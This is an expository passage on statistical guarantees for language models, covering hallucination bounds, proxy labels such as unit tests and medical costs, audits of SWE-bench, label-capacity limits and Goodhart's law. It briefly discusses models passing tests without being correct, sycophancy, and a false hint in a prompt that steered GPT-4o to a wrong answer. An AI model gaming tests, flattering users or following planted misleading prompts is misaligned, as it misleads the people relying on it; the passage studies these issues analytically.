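Take any property g(x) of a text, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It could be whether the text contains an insult or whether a program compiles. Pinsker's inequality implies that

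| E_q[g] − E_p[g] | ≤ sqrt( KL(p‖q) / 2 )

A small excess log loss therefore keeps every such property close to its average in the data, including properties nobody thought of during training. The inequality holds even if no one can compute g.

For a single token with an excess of 0.01 nats, the limit is sqrt(0.005), or about 0.07. If 3% of the next tokens in the source have some unwanted property, at most about 10% of the model's tokens have it. Over a document, the tokens' excesses add up. At 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has an excess of 10 nats, and the limit is sqrt(5), or about 2.2. Since a probability cannot change by more than 1, the inequality is vacuous from 2 nats, or 200 tokens, onward.

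A better inequality would not restore the guarantee, because two models can have nearly the same log loss and behave in completely different ways. An appendix to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It gives every real document at least one hundredth of the probability that the ordinary model does, so its log loss on each document is higher by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For a 1,000-token document, this is less than 0.005 nats per token.

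A generalization bound limits the total log loss, which is the entropy of the source plus the excess, KL(p‖q). Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so the bound doesn't determine the excess. Any model's expected log loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the entropy, and better models tighten it, but a lower bound would require assumptions about how text arises. In the compute-optimal example of Finzi and colleagues, the guarantee was 3.8 nats per token. Even for a single token, Pinsker's inequality would give a limit below 1 on the total variation distance only if the entropy were known to exceed 1.8 nats per token.

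A model that closely matches its data also reproduces the data's faults. If 3% of the medical answers in the source are unsound, a model with zero excess log loss will give unsound answers exactly 3% of the time. A clinic that wants a rate of 0.1% must move the model away from the distribution that minimizes log loss.

### One predictor for many losses

In Seldin's fire alarm example, the strategy had to change when the value of the house changed. An alternative is to train a model that outputs the probability of a fire and apply the costs afterward. At the original cost ratio of 1,500, the owner should call the fire brigade when the probability exceeds 1/1,501. At a ratio of 5,000, the threshold drops to 1/5,001 and the model stays the same.

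This works perfectly if the probabilities are exactly right, which training can't ensure. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, ask for less. They fix a family of losses and a class C of competing models. An omnipredictor is a single predictor p that satisfies, for every loss ℓ in the family,

E[ ℓ( k_ℓ(p(x)), y ) ] ≤ min over c in C of E[ ℓ( c(x), y ) ] + ε

Here k_ℓ is a simple rule, such as a threshold, that turns the prediction into a decision. It depends on the loss but needs no further training data, so the predictor does nearly as well on each loss as a model from C trained for that loss.

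Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor has this property for convex losses that satisfy mild conditions. When a calibrated predictor gives an event a probability of 10%, the event happens 10% of the time. Multicalibration requires this to hold within many overlapping subgroups as well, here defined by the models in C. Calibration lets a user calculate the expected loss of each decision from the prediction alone. The subgroup condition ensures that no model in C can achieve a lower loss by exploiting systematic errors in the predictions. The guarantee is only relative to C, so if every model in C performs badly on some loss, the omnipredictor may too.

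All these results require both losses to depend on the same recorded outcome. The hinge loss and classification error use the same label y, and an omnipredictor's losses differ only in the penalty they assign to each decision when y occurs. Pinsker's inequality compares how often a property occurs in two distributions of the same kind of text, so the text alone must determine whether the property holds. If the clinic's labels record whether a nurse found a message urgent, but the clinic wants to know whether the patient was in danger, none of these inequalities connects the two.

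### Calibrated models that must hallucinate

Truth seems to meet the condition because, given the facts of the world, a statement's text determines whether it is true. If the training documents contain no falsehoods, Pinsker's inequality implies that a model with almost no excess log loss would produce almost no falsehoods. But Kalai and Vempala show that for some facts no learning algorithm can reach such a low excess loss. They also show that a model that predicts as well as its data allow will state plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, at a predictable rate.

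Suppose each document states one person's birthday, and 20% of the training documents state a birthday that appears only once in the training data. The Good–Turing estimator uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate how often the next observation will be new. It predicts that about 20% of future documents will state a birthday that isn't in the training data. A model whose probabilities match these frequencies assigns about 20% of its probability to unseen birthdays. Nothing in the training data distinguishes a person's correct date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements, and about 20% of the statements the model generates are false.

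Kalai and Vempala's theorem holds for any learning algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3r/δ − sqrt( 6 ln(6/δ) / n )

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the n training documents, divided by n. The term r is an upper limit on the ratio of facts to falsehoods. To measure miscalibration, we group statements by the probability the model gives them and check whether each group is as common in the model's output as in real documents.

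The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, the training data contain no falsehoods, falsehoods far outnumber facts, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Relaxing the last assumption gives a weaker bound. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most the monofact rate, so the lower bound can't be much higher in general.

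The third term can be large enough to make the bound vacuous. For birthdays, r is 1/364, so at 99% confidence the term is 300/364, or about 0.82. The theorem is better suited to more detailed facts, such as who ate what, where and when, because falsehoods of this kind outnumber facts by millions to one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a sharper argument that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They relate generating text to the task of judging whether a given text is valid. In that task, half the examples are texts from the training distribution, all assumed valid, and half are errors drawn uniformly from a set E. To use a language model as the judge, one accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With V the set of valid texts, the result is

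generation error ≥ 2 · judging error − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

where miscalibration is now the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof splits twice the judging error into two parts, the share of real text that the judge rejects and the fraction of E that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the fraction accepted is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of real text rejected and the probability that the model generates a rejected text differ by the miscalibration. The latter probability is split between rejected errors and rejected valid texts. Each rejected valid text has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. Adding these up gives the inequality.

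For random facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

For a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, this gives about 19% for a calibrated model.

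Pinsker's inequality still holds in this example. If there are 365 possible dates and the model has no information on 20% of the people it is asked about, its average excess log loss is 0.2 · ln 365, or about 1.2 nats per answer. At that excess, the inequality would allow a false-answer rate of up to 77%. Training can't reduce this excess, because the missing dates are not in the data.

Both theorems subtract a miscalibration term, so they constrain only models that are close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces such models. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would lower its log loss. A model that training has brought to a local minimum should therefore have little miscalibration, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment. Low log loss alone would not be enough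 for the argument, because if the "yay" model answered "I don't know" instead, it would almost never hallucinate, and its log loss would rise by at most 4.6 nats per document.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is any statement that has some chance of appearing in the source of the documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that their proof would work for any other set of facts, with more notation. The inequality therefore still holds, but its relevance to truth depends on whether someone can specify such a set for which the assumptions hold.

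Those assumptions are idealizations. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real training data to increase hallucinations, which is plausible. Kalai and Vempala concede that other departures from the model, such as documents with several facts, might reduce them. The theorem also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, a notorious kind of hallucination. Most publications appear many times in a large corpus, so their monofact rate is low. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as limited model capacity.

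Neither theorem shows that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Developers can train a pretrained model to behave more like this system, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

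Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and says it doesn't know the rest. A second model gives the same 60 answers and guesses at the other 40, getting four right. On pass-or-fail grading, the first model fails 40% of the questions and the second fails 36%. Every false answer counts as a failure, so an upper bound on the failure rate is also an upper bound on the rate of false answers. That bound is about 40% for the first model and about 36% for the second, while their actual rates of false answers are zero and 36%.

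Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and the first model scores 60 points while the second scores 28. A clinic can also use this score in a generalization bound. Because each question's score now ranges from −1 to 1, the margin is twice as wide as it would be for a score from 0 to 1. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the margin is ten times as wide as for a score from 0 to 1.

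## When the recorded label is not the property

The inequalities between losses require a record of the outcome that matters, but the recorded label is often only close to that outcome. A set of unit tests records whether a program gave the expected output on a few inputs, and a hospital bill records what a treatment cost. In such cases, the sample contains no information about how much the label differs from the target property.

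### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a company collects programs that a language model wrote for thousands of tasks. For each task, it records the instructions, the program and the result of the unit tests, and 70% of the programs pass. We call a program correct if it does what its users need on every permitted input.

One of the tasks is to sort a list of names. The program sorts by the numerical codes of the characters, so it puts "Émile" after "Zoe". It passes its tests, none of which contains an accented letter. The program is correct if the list goes to another program that needs exactly this order, but wrong if people read the list and expect to find Émile near Emily. The instructions, the program and the test result are the same in both cases.

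The difference can extend to the whole collection. Say every program that passes its tests is correct in World A, while in World B 40% of the passing programs fail on some input the tests leave out. If the programs that fail their tests are wrong in both worlds, 70% of all programs are correct in World A and 42% in World B. The recorded data still have the same distribution in both, since the worlds differ only in something nobody recorded.

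Suppose a procedure uses the record to compute a lower limit L on the correct rate, and L is valid with at least 95% probability in whichever world the company is in. In World B, where the correct rate is 42%, L must then be at most 42% with at least 95% probability. The distribution of L depends only on the distribution of the record, which is the same in both worlds, so L must also be at most 42% with at least 95% probability in World A, where the correct rate is 70%. A procedure that usually reported a limit of 65% in World A would usually report 65% in World B too, where it would be false.

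This holds for any number of tasks and any learning algorithm. The 40% figure was also arbitrary. If nothing limits how much the tests miss, the same record could come from a world where every passing program is wrong somewhere, so the only lower limit on correctness that holds in all worlds is zero.

The argument rules out a guarantee, but a passed test can still be evidence. A developer who has used similar tests for years may have good reason to think that World A is three times as likely as World B. The record is equally probable in both worlds, so it leaves those odds at three to one, and the developer's reason has to come from outside the record. The argument no longer applies if the record includes something that differs between the worlds, such as users' complaints about accented names, or if the company can justify an assumption that excludes World B.

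### Correcting for known verifier errors

One such assumption is that the verifier's error rates are known. Let a be the probability that a wrong answer passes and b the probability that a correct answer fails. If c is the share of correct answers, the pass rate p has two sources, the correct answers that pass and the wrong answers that pass:

p = c · (1 − b) + (1 − c) · a

Solving for c gives

c = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

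If the pass rate is 0.70 and b = 0.05, the correct rate is about 0.67 (0.50/0.75) when a = 0.2 and about 0.44 (0.20/0.45) when a = 0.5. The two worlds above are special cases with b = 0. In World A, a is also 0. In World B, 58% of all programs are wrong and 28% are wrong but pass, so a is 28/58, or about 0.48, and the formula gives a correct rate of 42%.

The formula requires a + b to be less than 1. If the sum is 1, correct and wrong answers pass equally often, so the pass rate does not depend on c. The correction also magnifies sampling error more as the sum approaches 1, because it divides any margin on p by 1 − a − b. The margin of 7.7 points that Zhu and colleagues certified for test-passing code would become 10.3 points with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, and 17.1 points with a = 0.5 and the same b.

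A designer who knows only an upper limit on a can still calculate a guaranteed minimum for the correct rate. The correct rate decreases with a and increases with b, so it is lowest when a is at its limit and b is zero. With p = 0.70, the correct rate is at least 0.625 if a is at most 0.2, and at least 0.40 if a is at most 0.5. The guaranteed minimum reaches zero when the limit on a is 0.70.

Both error rates depend on the model as well as the tests. On the same tests, the rate a will be low for a model that makes crude mistakes, because almost any test catches them, and high for a model whose mistakes occur only on rare inputs. So a developer can't measure a on one model and assume it for another. Training against the tests can also raise it.

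### Cost in place of need

An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity can mislead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs.

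The algorithm predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same health needs, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so predicted cost understated their relative need. Even with a valid and tight generalization bound on the error in predicted cost, the algorithm would still have passed over many patients who needed help.

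Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Social scientists use the term construct validity for whether a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Predicting the measurement accurately can't show whether it does. Researchers instead check whether the measurement agrees with other measures of the same concept, and whether it differs between groups for reasons unrelated to the concept. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because the hospital's records also contained diagnoses and test results. If the records had contained only costs, they would have been in the same position as the company with its two worlds. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect proxy for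 need, because doctors can't diagnose patients who never see them.

### Test-passing patches and maintainers' judgements

Software makes it possible to check a proxy against a judgement that matters in practice. The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a patch (a proposed change to the code), and they can find a patch unacceptable even when it passes all its tests.

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, first examined this in a small study, *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects without seeing the tests, and its patches passed the tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged none ready to merge.

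Four of those 15 patches had passed. One of the four had faulty core functionality, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable. These are rough estimates from very few patches, and METR relied on its own judgement rather than that of the projects' maintainers.

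A follow-up by METR (2026) used real maintainers and more data. Its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The benchmark grades each patch with tests the model can't see. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI.

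The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their verdicts are noisy. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points lower than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

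How much this counts against the tests depends on the target property. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which the tests were never meant to detect. They rejected others for not solving the problem or for breaking other code, and The Decoder, a news site, stresses that many rejections were for these functional reasons. So the tests did pass some code that did not work, but the 24.2 points overstate how often this happened.

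In the correction formula, a is the share of unacceptable patches that pass, which differs from the share of passing patches that maintainers reject. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of patches pass, maintainers would reject half of those, and every patch that fails the tests is unacceptable. Then 70% of all patches are unacceptable, and 30% are unacceptable but pass, so a is 30/70, or about 0.43. With b = 0, the formula gives the correct acceptable rate of 30%, whereas using 0.5 for a would give 20%.

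METR's main analysis assumes that b is zero. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. This is weak evidence about b because the researchers did not pick the patches at random, but correcting for the observed rate barely changed the results.

The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR notes that newer ones might do better. Each model had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback, so the study doesn't show that the models couldn't have satisfied the maintainers. This matters less for a certificate, because a bound on the pass rate covers the patches that the model submits under the tested conditions, and about half of those that passed were not mergeable.

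### Tests that reject working code

Errors in the other direction can be just as large. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

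Most of these faults make correct patches fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require implementation details that the description doesn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a patch that fixes the problem without creating a function of that name fails before the tests run. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for extra functionality. For example, one problem's description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a human patch that fixed three.

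The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to check problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated.

OpenAI's audit and METR's study examined different samples and used different standards, which is why their findings about the tests seem to conflict. OpenAI examined problems on which a model kept failing, where wrongful failures are common. METR mostly examined patches that had passed, where the only possible errors are wrongful passes. OpenAI asked whether a patch that works would pass the tests, a lower standard than METR's, which was whether a maintainer would merge it. If the tests reject a patch that works but is badly written,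 that can count as a wrongful failure under OpenAI's standard and a rightful one under METR's.

The audit also found a problem with the sample. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, because the projects are public and were in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a detail that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included that detail from the project's release notes. Such a patch may be correct, but a pass rate on problems the model has already seen is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones, even if the verifier makes no errors.

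OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

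OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts make correct patches fail, as do misleading prompts, which direct a model towards behaviour that the tests reject. Low-coverage tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch can pass. The agents assigned 4.1% of the benchmark to this last type, while the human reviewers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4%.

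Even the higher figure may be too low. The filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, which are good for finding tests that are too strict. But when tests are too lax, a wrong patch passes, and there may be no failure to investigate. Missing lax tests is worse for a designer who wants a guarantee of correctness, because an undetected increase in a makes the certificate false, while an undetected increase in b only makes it too cautious.

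Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of error on SWE-bench Pro. According to ProPakistani (2026), it took 30 random tasks, had 10 model configurations attempt each one three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each patch solved the task. The tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve reported much lower rates for its own benchmark, 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the language model judging the patches can also make mistakes.

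The figures 0.085 and 0.24 are probably shares of all attempts, not the rates a and b in the correction formula. VentureBeat reports that about 32% of the verdicts were wrong, which is roughly the sum of the two. If so, the correct rate is the pass rate minus 8.5 points plus 24 points, or 15.5 points above the pass rate. For a model with a pass rate of 50%, the correct rate would be 65.5%. The other 34.5% of its patches would be wrong, and about a quarter of those would pass the tests, so a would be about 0.25 rather than 0.085.

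On these figures, the specification gap on SWE-bench Pro is negative, so a certificate based on the pass rate would be conservative because the overall pass rate understates the model's ability. But a user who deploys only the patches that pass doesn't benefit from the correct patches that failed. With a pass rate of 50%, 17% of the deployed patches would be wrong.

### A floor that more labels cannot lower

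Human feedback has the same weakness as unit tests, since a rating records what a person noticed and managed to express. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models this as a chain in which the target U, what the person truly wants, produces an internal judgement H, which produces a recorded label Y. Each stage can lose information. The capacity C is an upper limit on the average information a label carries about the target, given the context.

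To derive a lower limit on the true risk, Cao considers M possible targets, all equally likely. Each has an action that suits it, with a loss of at most ε, and any action that points to the wrong target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits how reliably anyone can identify one of M equally likely possibilities from limited information. It yields

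true risk ≥ (ε + Δ) · max( 0, 1 − (C + ln 2) / ln M )

with C in nats. Suppose a patient's priorities could take any of 1,024 forms, a label carries 2 bits about which form applies, and an action is either right or wrong, so that ε = 0 and Δ = 1. In bits, ln M becomes 10 and ln 2 becomes 1, so the risk is at least 1 − 3/10, or 70%. To bring this floor down to 10%, a label would have to carry 8 bits.

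The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. More examples can teach a system to interpret labels better, but even a system that interprets them perfectly can't recover information that a label doesn't contain. This is a quantitative analogue of the two-world argument, with 1,024 worlds instead of two and labels that give some information about which one is real.

The claim that adding labels can't lower the floor applies to adding more examples of the same kind, not to repeated or richer feedback on each one. In Cao's model, every example has a fresh target and a single label, so labels on other examples give no information about the current target. If five people with the same priorities each rated the same case, and each rating added 2 bits of new information, the total would be 10 bits and the floor would vanish. In Cao's framework, this would be an increase in capacity.

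The theorem also assumes that the context gives no clue to which of the M targets is the right one. This doesn't fit most practical uses well, because a patient's question usually reveals much about what they want. Cao proves the floor for a specially constructed mixture of targets, and a real distribution may be much easier. Getting a number from the formula for an actual feedback system would require measuring C and M.

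Cao pairs the floor with a PAC-Bayes upper bound. On its own, this bound concerns the observed risk, the expected value of a loss that depends on the recorded label Y and not on the target U. The floor concerns the true risk, so in general the two don't enclose the same quantity. Cao states two conditions under which they do. The training data must come from the same mixture of targets that the floor uses, and the loss in the bound must be the "canonical" one,

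canonical loss = E[ true loss of the action | label, context ]

By the law of total expectation, the average of this loss over labels and contexts is exactly the true risk.

Here is a simplified version with the clinic's figures. The grader passes 95% of all answers, and 12% of all answers pass but are unsound. A passing answer should therefore get a loss of 12/95, or about 0.126, instead of 0. The grader fails the other 5%, and three fifths of those are unsound, so a failing answer should get a loss of 0.6 instead of 1. The average loss is then 0.95 · 0.126 + 0.05 · 0.6 = 0.15, which is the true rate of unsound answers.

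The identity is correct, but finding the values 0.126 and 0.6 requires physicians' verdicts. The canonical loss requires knowing how the true target is distributed given the label, which no one can learn from the labels alone. Cao also gives a weaker condition. If the canonical loss is never more than α times the observed loss plus β, the true risk is at most α times the observed risk plus β. For the clinic, α = 0.474 and β = 0.126 satisfy this condition. Finding these constants requires the same outside knowledge, and a designer who merely assumes them has not addressed the specification gap.

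Expressing the upper bound through the same capacity C creates a further difficulty. To do this, Cao shows that the expected divergence term is at most m · C for m examples, plus some other non-negative terms. This limit grows with the sample, as the divergence does in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, so the margin again levels off, here at sqrt(C/2) or higher. For labels of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, that is at least 0.83. The actual divergence in a training run may be far smaller, in which case the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound is informative, but not because of the capacity.

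Cao suggests that the framework may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Once a model has learned what it can about the target from the labels, further training can only fit the labelers' quirks. This mechanism is plausible, but the bounds don't show that it causes sycophancy.

### Predicting mistakes without the safe answers

Even if the correct responses exist, it may be hard to compute how often a model will depart from them. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue this for requests that a model is supposed to handle with special care. They represent each safe response by the tokens it contains. They treat the model as a learner that judges, one token at a time, whether a candidate token belongs to the safe response, and they count each wrong judgement as a mistake.

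Littlestone's dimension is the lowest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee, whichever safe response turns out to be the right one. Spelda and Stritecky rely on a theorem by Manurangsi and Rubinstein, who showed that if a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems is true, no algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a certain constant factor in polynomial time, even with a complete table of tokens and responses. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that users can't predict how many mistakes a model will make before seeing its response. They consider this an advantage because attackers can't predict it either.

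The theorem supports a narrower conclusion. It concerns close estimates of the dimension, but a safe upper limit is easy to compute. With N possible responses, a learner can always follow the majority of those not yet ruled out. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 responses. The theorem is also about the hardest tables, and nobody has shown that the safe responses of a real model form such a table. It also doesn't cover average behaviour. A clinic whose physicians read a random sample of answers can estimate the rate of unsound ones with Hoeffding's inequality, without computing any dimension.

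Spelda and Stritecky use one preferred response as the label and count each departure from it as a mistake, so a safe answer in different words can contain many mistakes.

Their demonstration uses only a handful of prompts. They asked GPT-4o what follows from the fact that Littlestone's dimension is hard to compute, and chose a 13-token sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe response. Without the paper attached, GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer in different words. With it attached, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both began with the chosen sentence, as predicted. The demonstration shows that a document in the prompt can steer a model, but it doesn't test whether prediction is computationally hard.

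Attackers don't need the dimension either. In another prompt, Spelda and Stritecky added a false hint that contradicted the safe response, and GPT-4o produced a wrong answer. They acknowledge that attackers will know some safe responses in practice and can use them this way. Their result is therefore better read as a limit on one method of prediction than as a barrier to certification or attack. It also differs in kind from the two-world argument, which would hold even for a company with unlimited computing power.

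## How selecting on the score widens the gap

A clinic that compares many models and keeps the one with the highest score tends to get a good model, but the score tends to overstate its quality. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar effect in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once policymakers relied on them for control. Goodhart's law generalizes his remark: a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize the measure.

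### Overfitting as Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. The goal is a good score on the population, the measure is the score on the sample, and the two differ by the sampling gap. Choosing the model with the best sample score favours models that were lucky with that sample.

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 candidate models, each of which would pass exactly 80% of all questions. On a sample of 100,000 questions, a model's pass rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so if the models' sampling errors are independent, the best one passes about 80.4% of the sample but only 80% of new questions.

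The union bound limits this damage by covering all the candidates at once. If the clinic divides δ = 0.05 equally among 1,000 candidates, the margin is sqrt(ln(1,000/0.05)/200,000), or 0.7 points. For a million candidates the margin is 0.9 points, but the clinic can make up for the larger pool with more data, since four times as many questions would halve the margin.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

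More data does not help when the population score itself stands in for something else. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the relation as

score = goal + discrepancy

For the clinic, the score is the share of all answers that the grader would pass, the goal is the share that are medically sound, and the discrepancy between them is the specification gap. The discrepancy is a lasting feature of the model, unlike luck with a sample. For example, one candidate may write in the assured style of the reference answers, so the grader misses its errors, and it will write the same way on the next 100,000 questions.

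Suppose the candidates' rates of sound answers are normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of one point. The discrepancies are independent of these rates and normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A candidate's score is the sum of the two, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest of 1,000 such scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.24 · 1.41, or about 4.6 points. Because the rates and discrepancies vary equally, each contributes on average half of those 4.6 points, about 2.3. On average, the winner therefore passes about 84.6% of questions, but only about 82.3% of its answers are sound.

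If the clinic tests the winner on fresh questions, the pass rate will again be about 84.6%. The generalization bound correctly certifies a pass rate of at least 83.9%, but the rate of sound answers is lower than that. The score makes the winner's advantage over the average candidate look twice as large as it is. If physicians had audited randomly chosen candidates, they would have found an average specification gap of zero, because the discrepancies of different models cancel. Selecting on the score favours models with positive discrepancies, so the discrepancies no longer cancel.

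Selecting on the score still gained the clinic 2.3 points of soundness, although selecting on a perfect measure would have gained 3.2. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a general formula for normal distributions: with N candidates, the winner's score grows roughly in proportion to sqrt(2 ln N), and the goal's share of it is always ρ², where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. Here ρ² is one half, so with a million candidates the winner would score about 6.9, of which 3.4 would be goal. Under this formula, stronger optimization keeps raising both the goal and the amount by which the score overstates it, although the paper concludes that stronger optimization does not help. A better grader raises the goal and reduces the overstatement. If the discrepancy's standard deviation were half a point, the best of 1,000 would score 3.6, of which 2.9 would be goal.

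### Thin and heavy tails

These results depend on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Under a power law, for example, a tenfold increase in x might divide the chance by 1,000, however large x already is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also study what happens when a designer keeps only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold without end. The main theorems make these assumptions:

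| Goal | Discrepancy | Expected goal as the threshold rises | Theorem from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Independent, exponential | Levels off below 1 | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Finite mean, no upper limit | Independent, tail thinner than any exponential | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Finite mean, tail sufficiently thinner than the discrepancy's | Independent, subexponential | Returns to the average of all candidates | Kwa and colleagues |
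| Normal | Jointly normal with the goal, smaller variance | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential | Power law, tends to be larger when the goal is lower | Falls to 0, its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Mean zero and same variance at every goal, heavier tail at lower goals | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

A discrepancy is subexponential if the sum of two independent draws exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single draw does. When the sum is very large, it is almost always because one of the two draws is very large. The goal's tail is "sufficiently thinner" than the discrepancy's if, for some p above 1, the ratio of the goal's tail to the discrepancy's tail, multiplied by tᵖ, goes to zero as the threshold t grows. Under both conditions, a very high score is almost always due to an extreme discrepancy, so it provides almost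 no information about the goal.

Suppose the candidates' goals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy is independent of the goal and exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for every x above 0.1. The expected goal is 0.5 without selection and about 0.92 among the top 5% of scores. It falls to 0.67 among the top one in 2,700 and to 0.52 among the top one in 1.2 million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the decline by how far candidates overshoot the threshold. In this example, with a threshold score of 2, a candidate with a goal of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 1, and those that reach it overshoot by 0.5 on average. A candidate with a goal of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 2, and those that reach it overshoot by 1 on average. The worst candidates above the threshold therefore have the highest average scores, and the correlation between score and goal is negative. If the discrepancy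 is exponentially distributed instead, the average overshoot is the same for every candidate once the threshold passes the highest possible goal, so the correlation is zero. If that discrepancy averages 0.1, the expected goal is 0.90 among the top 10% and stays there under stricter selection. If goal and discrepancy both follow power laws, the correlation among top candidates approaches 1 when the goal has the heavier tail and becomes negative when the discrepancy does.

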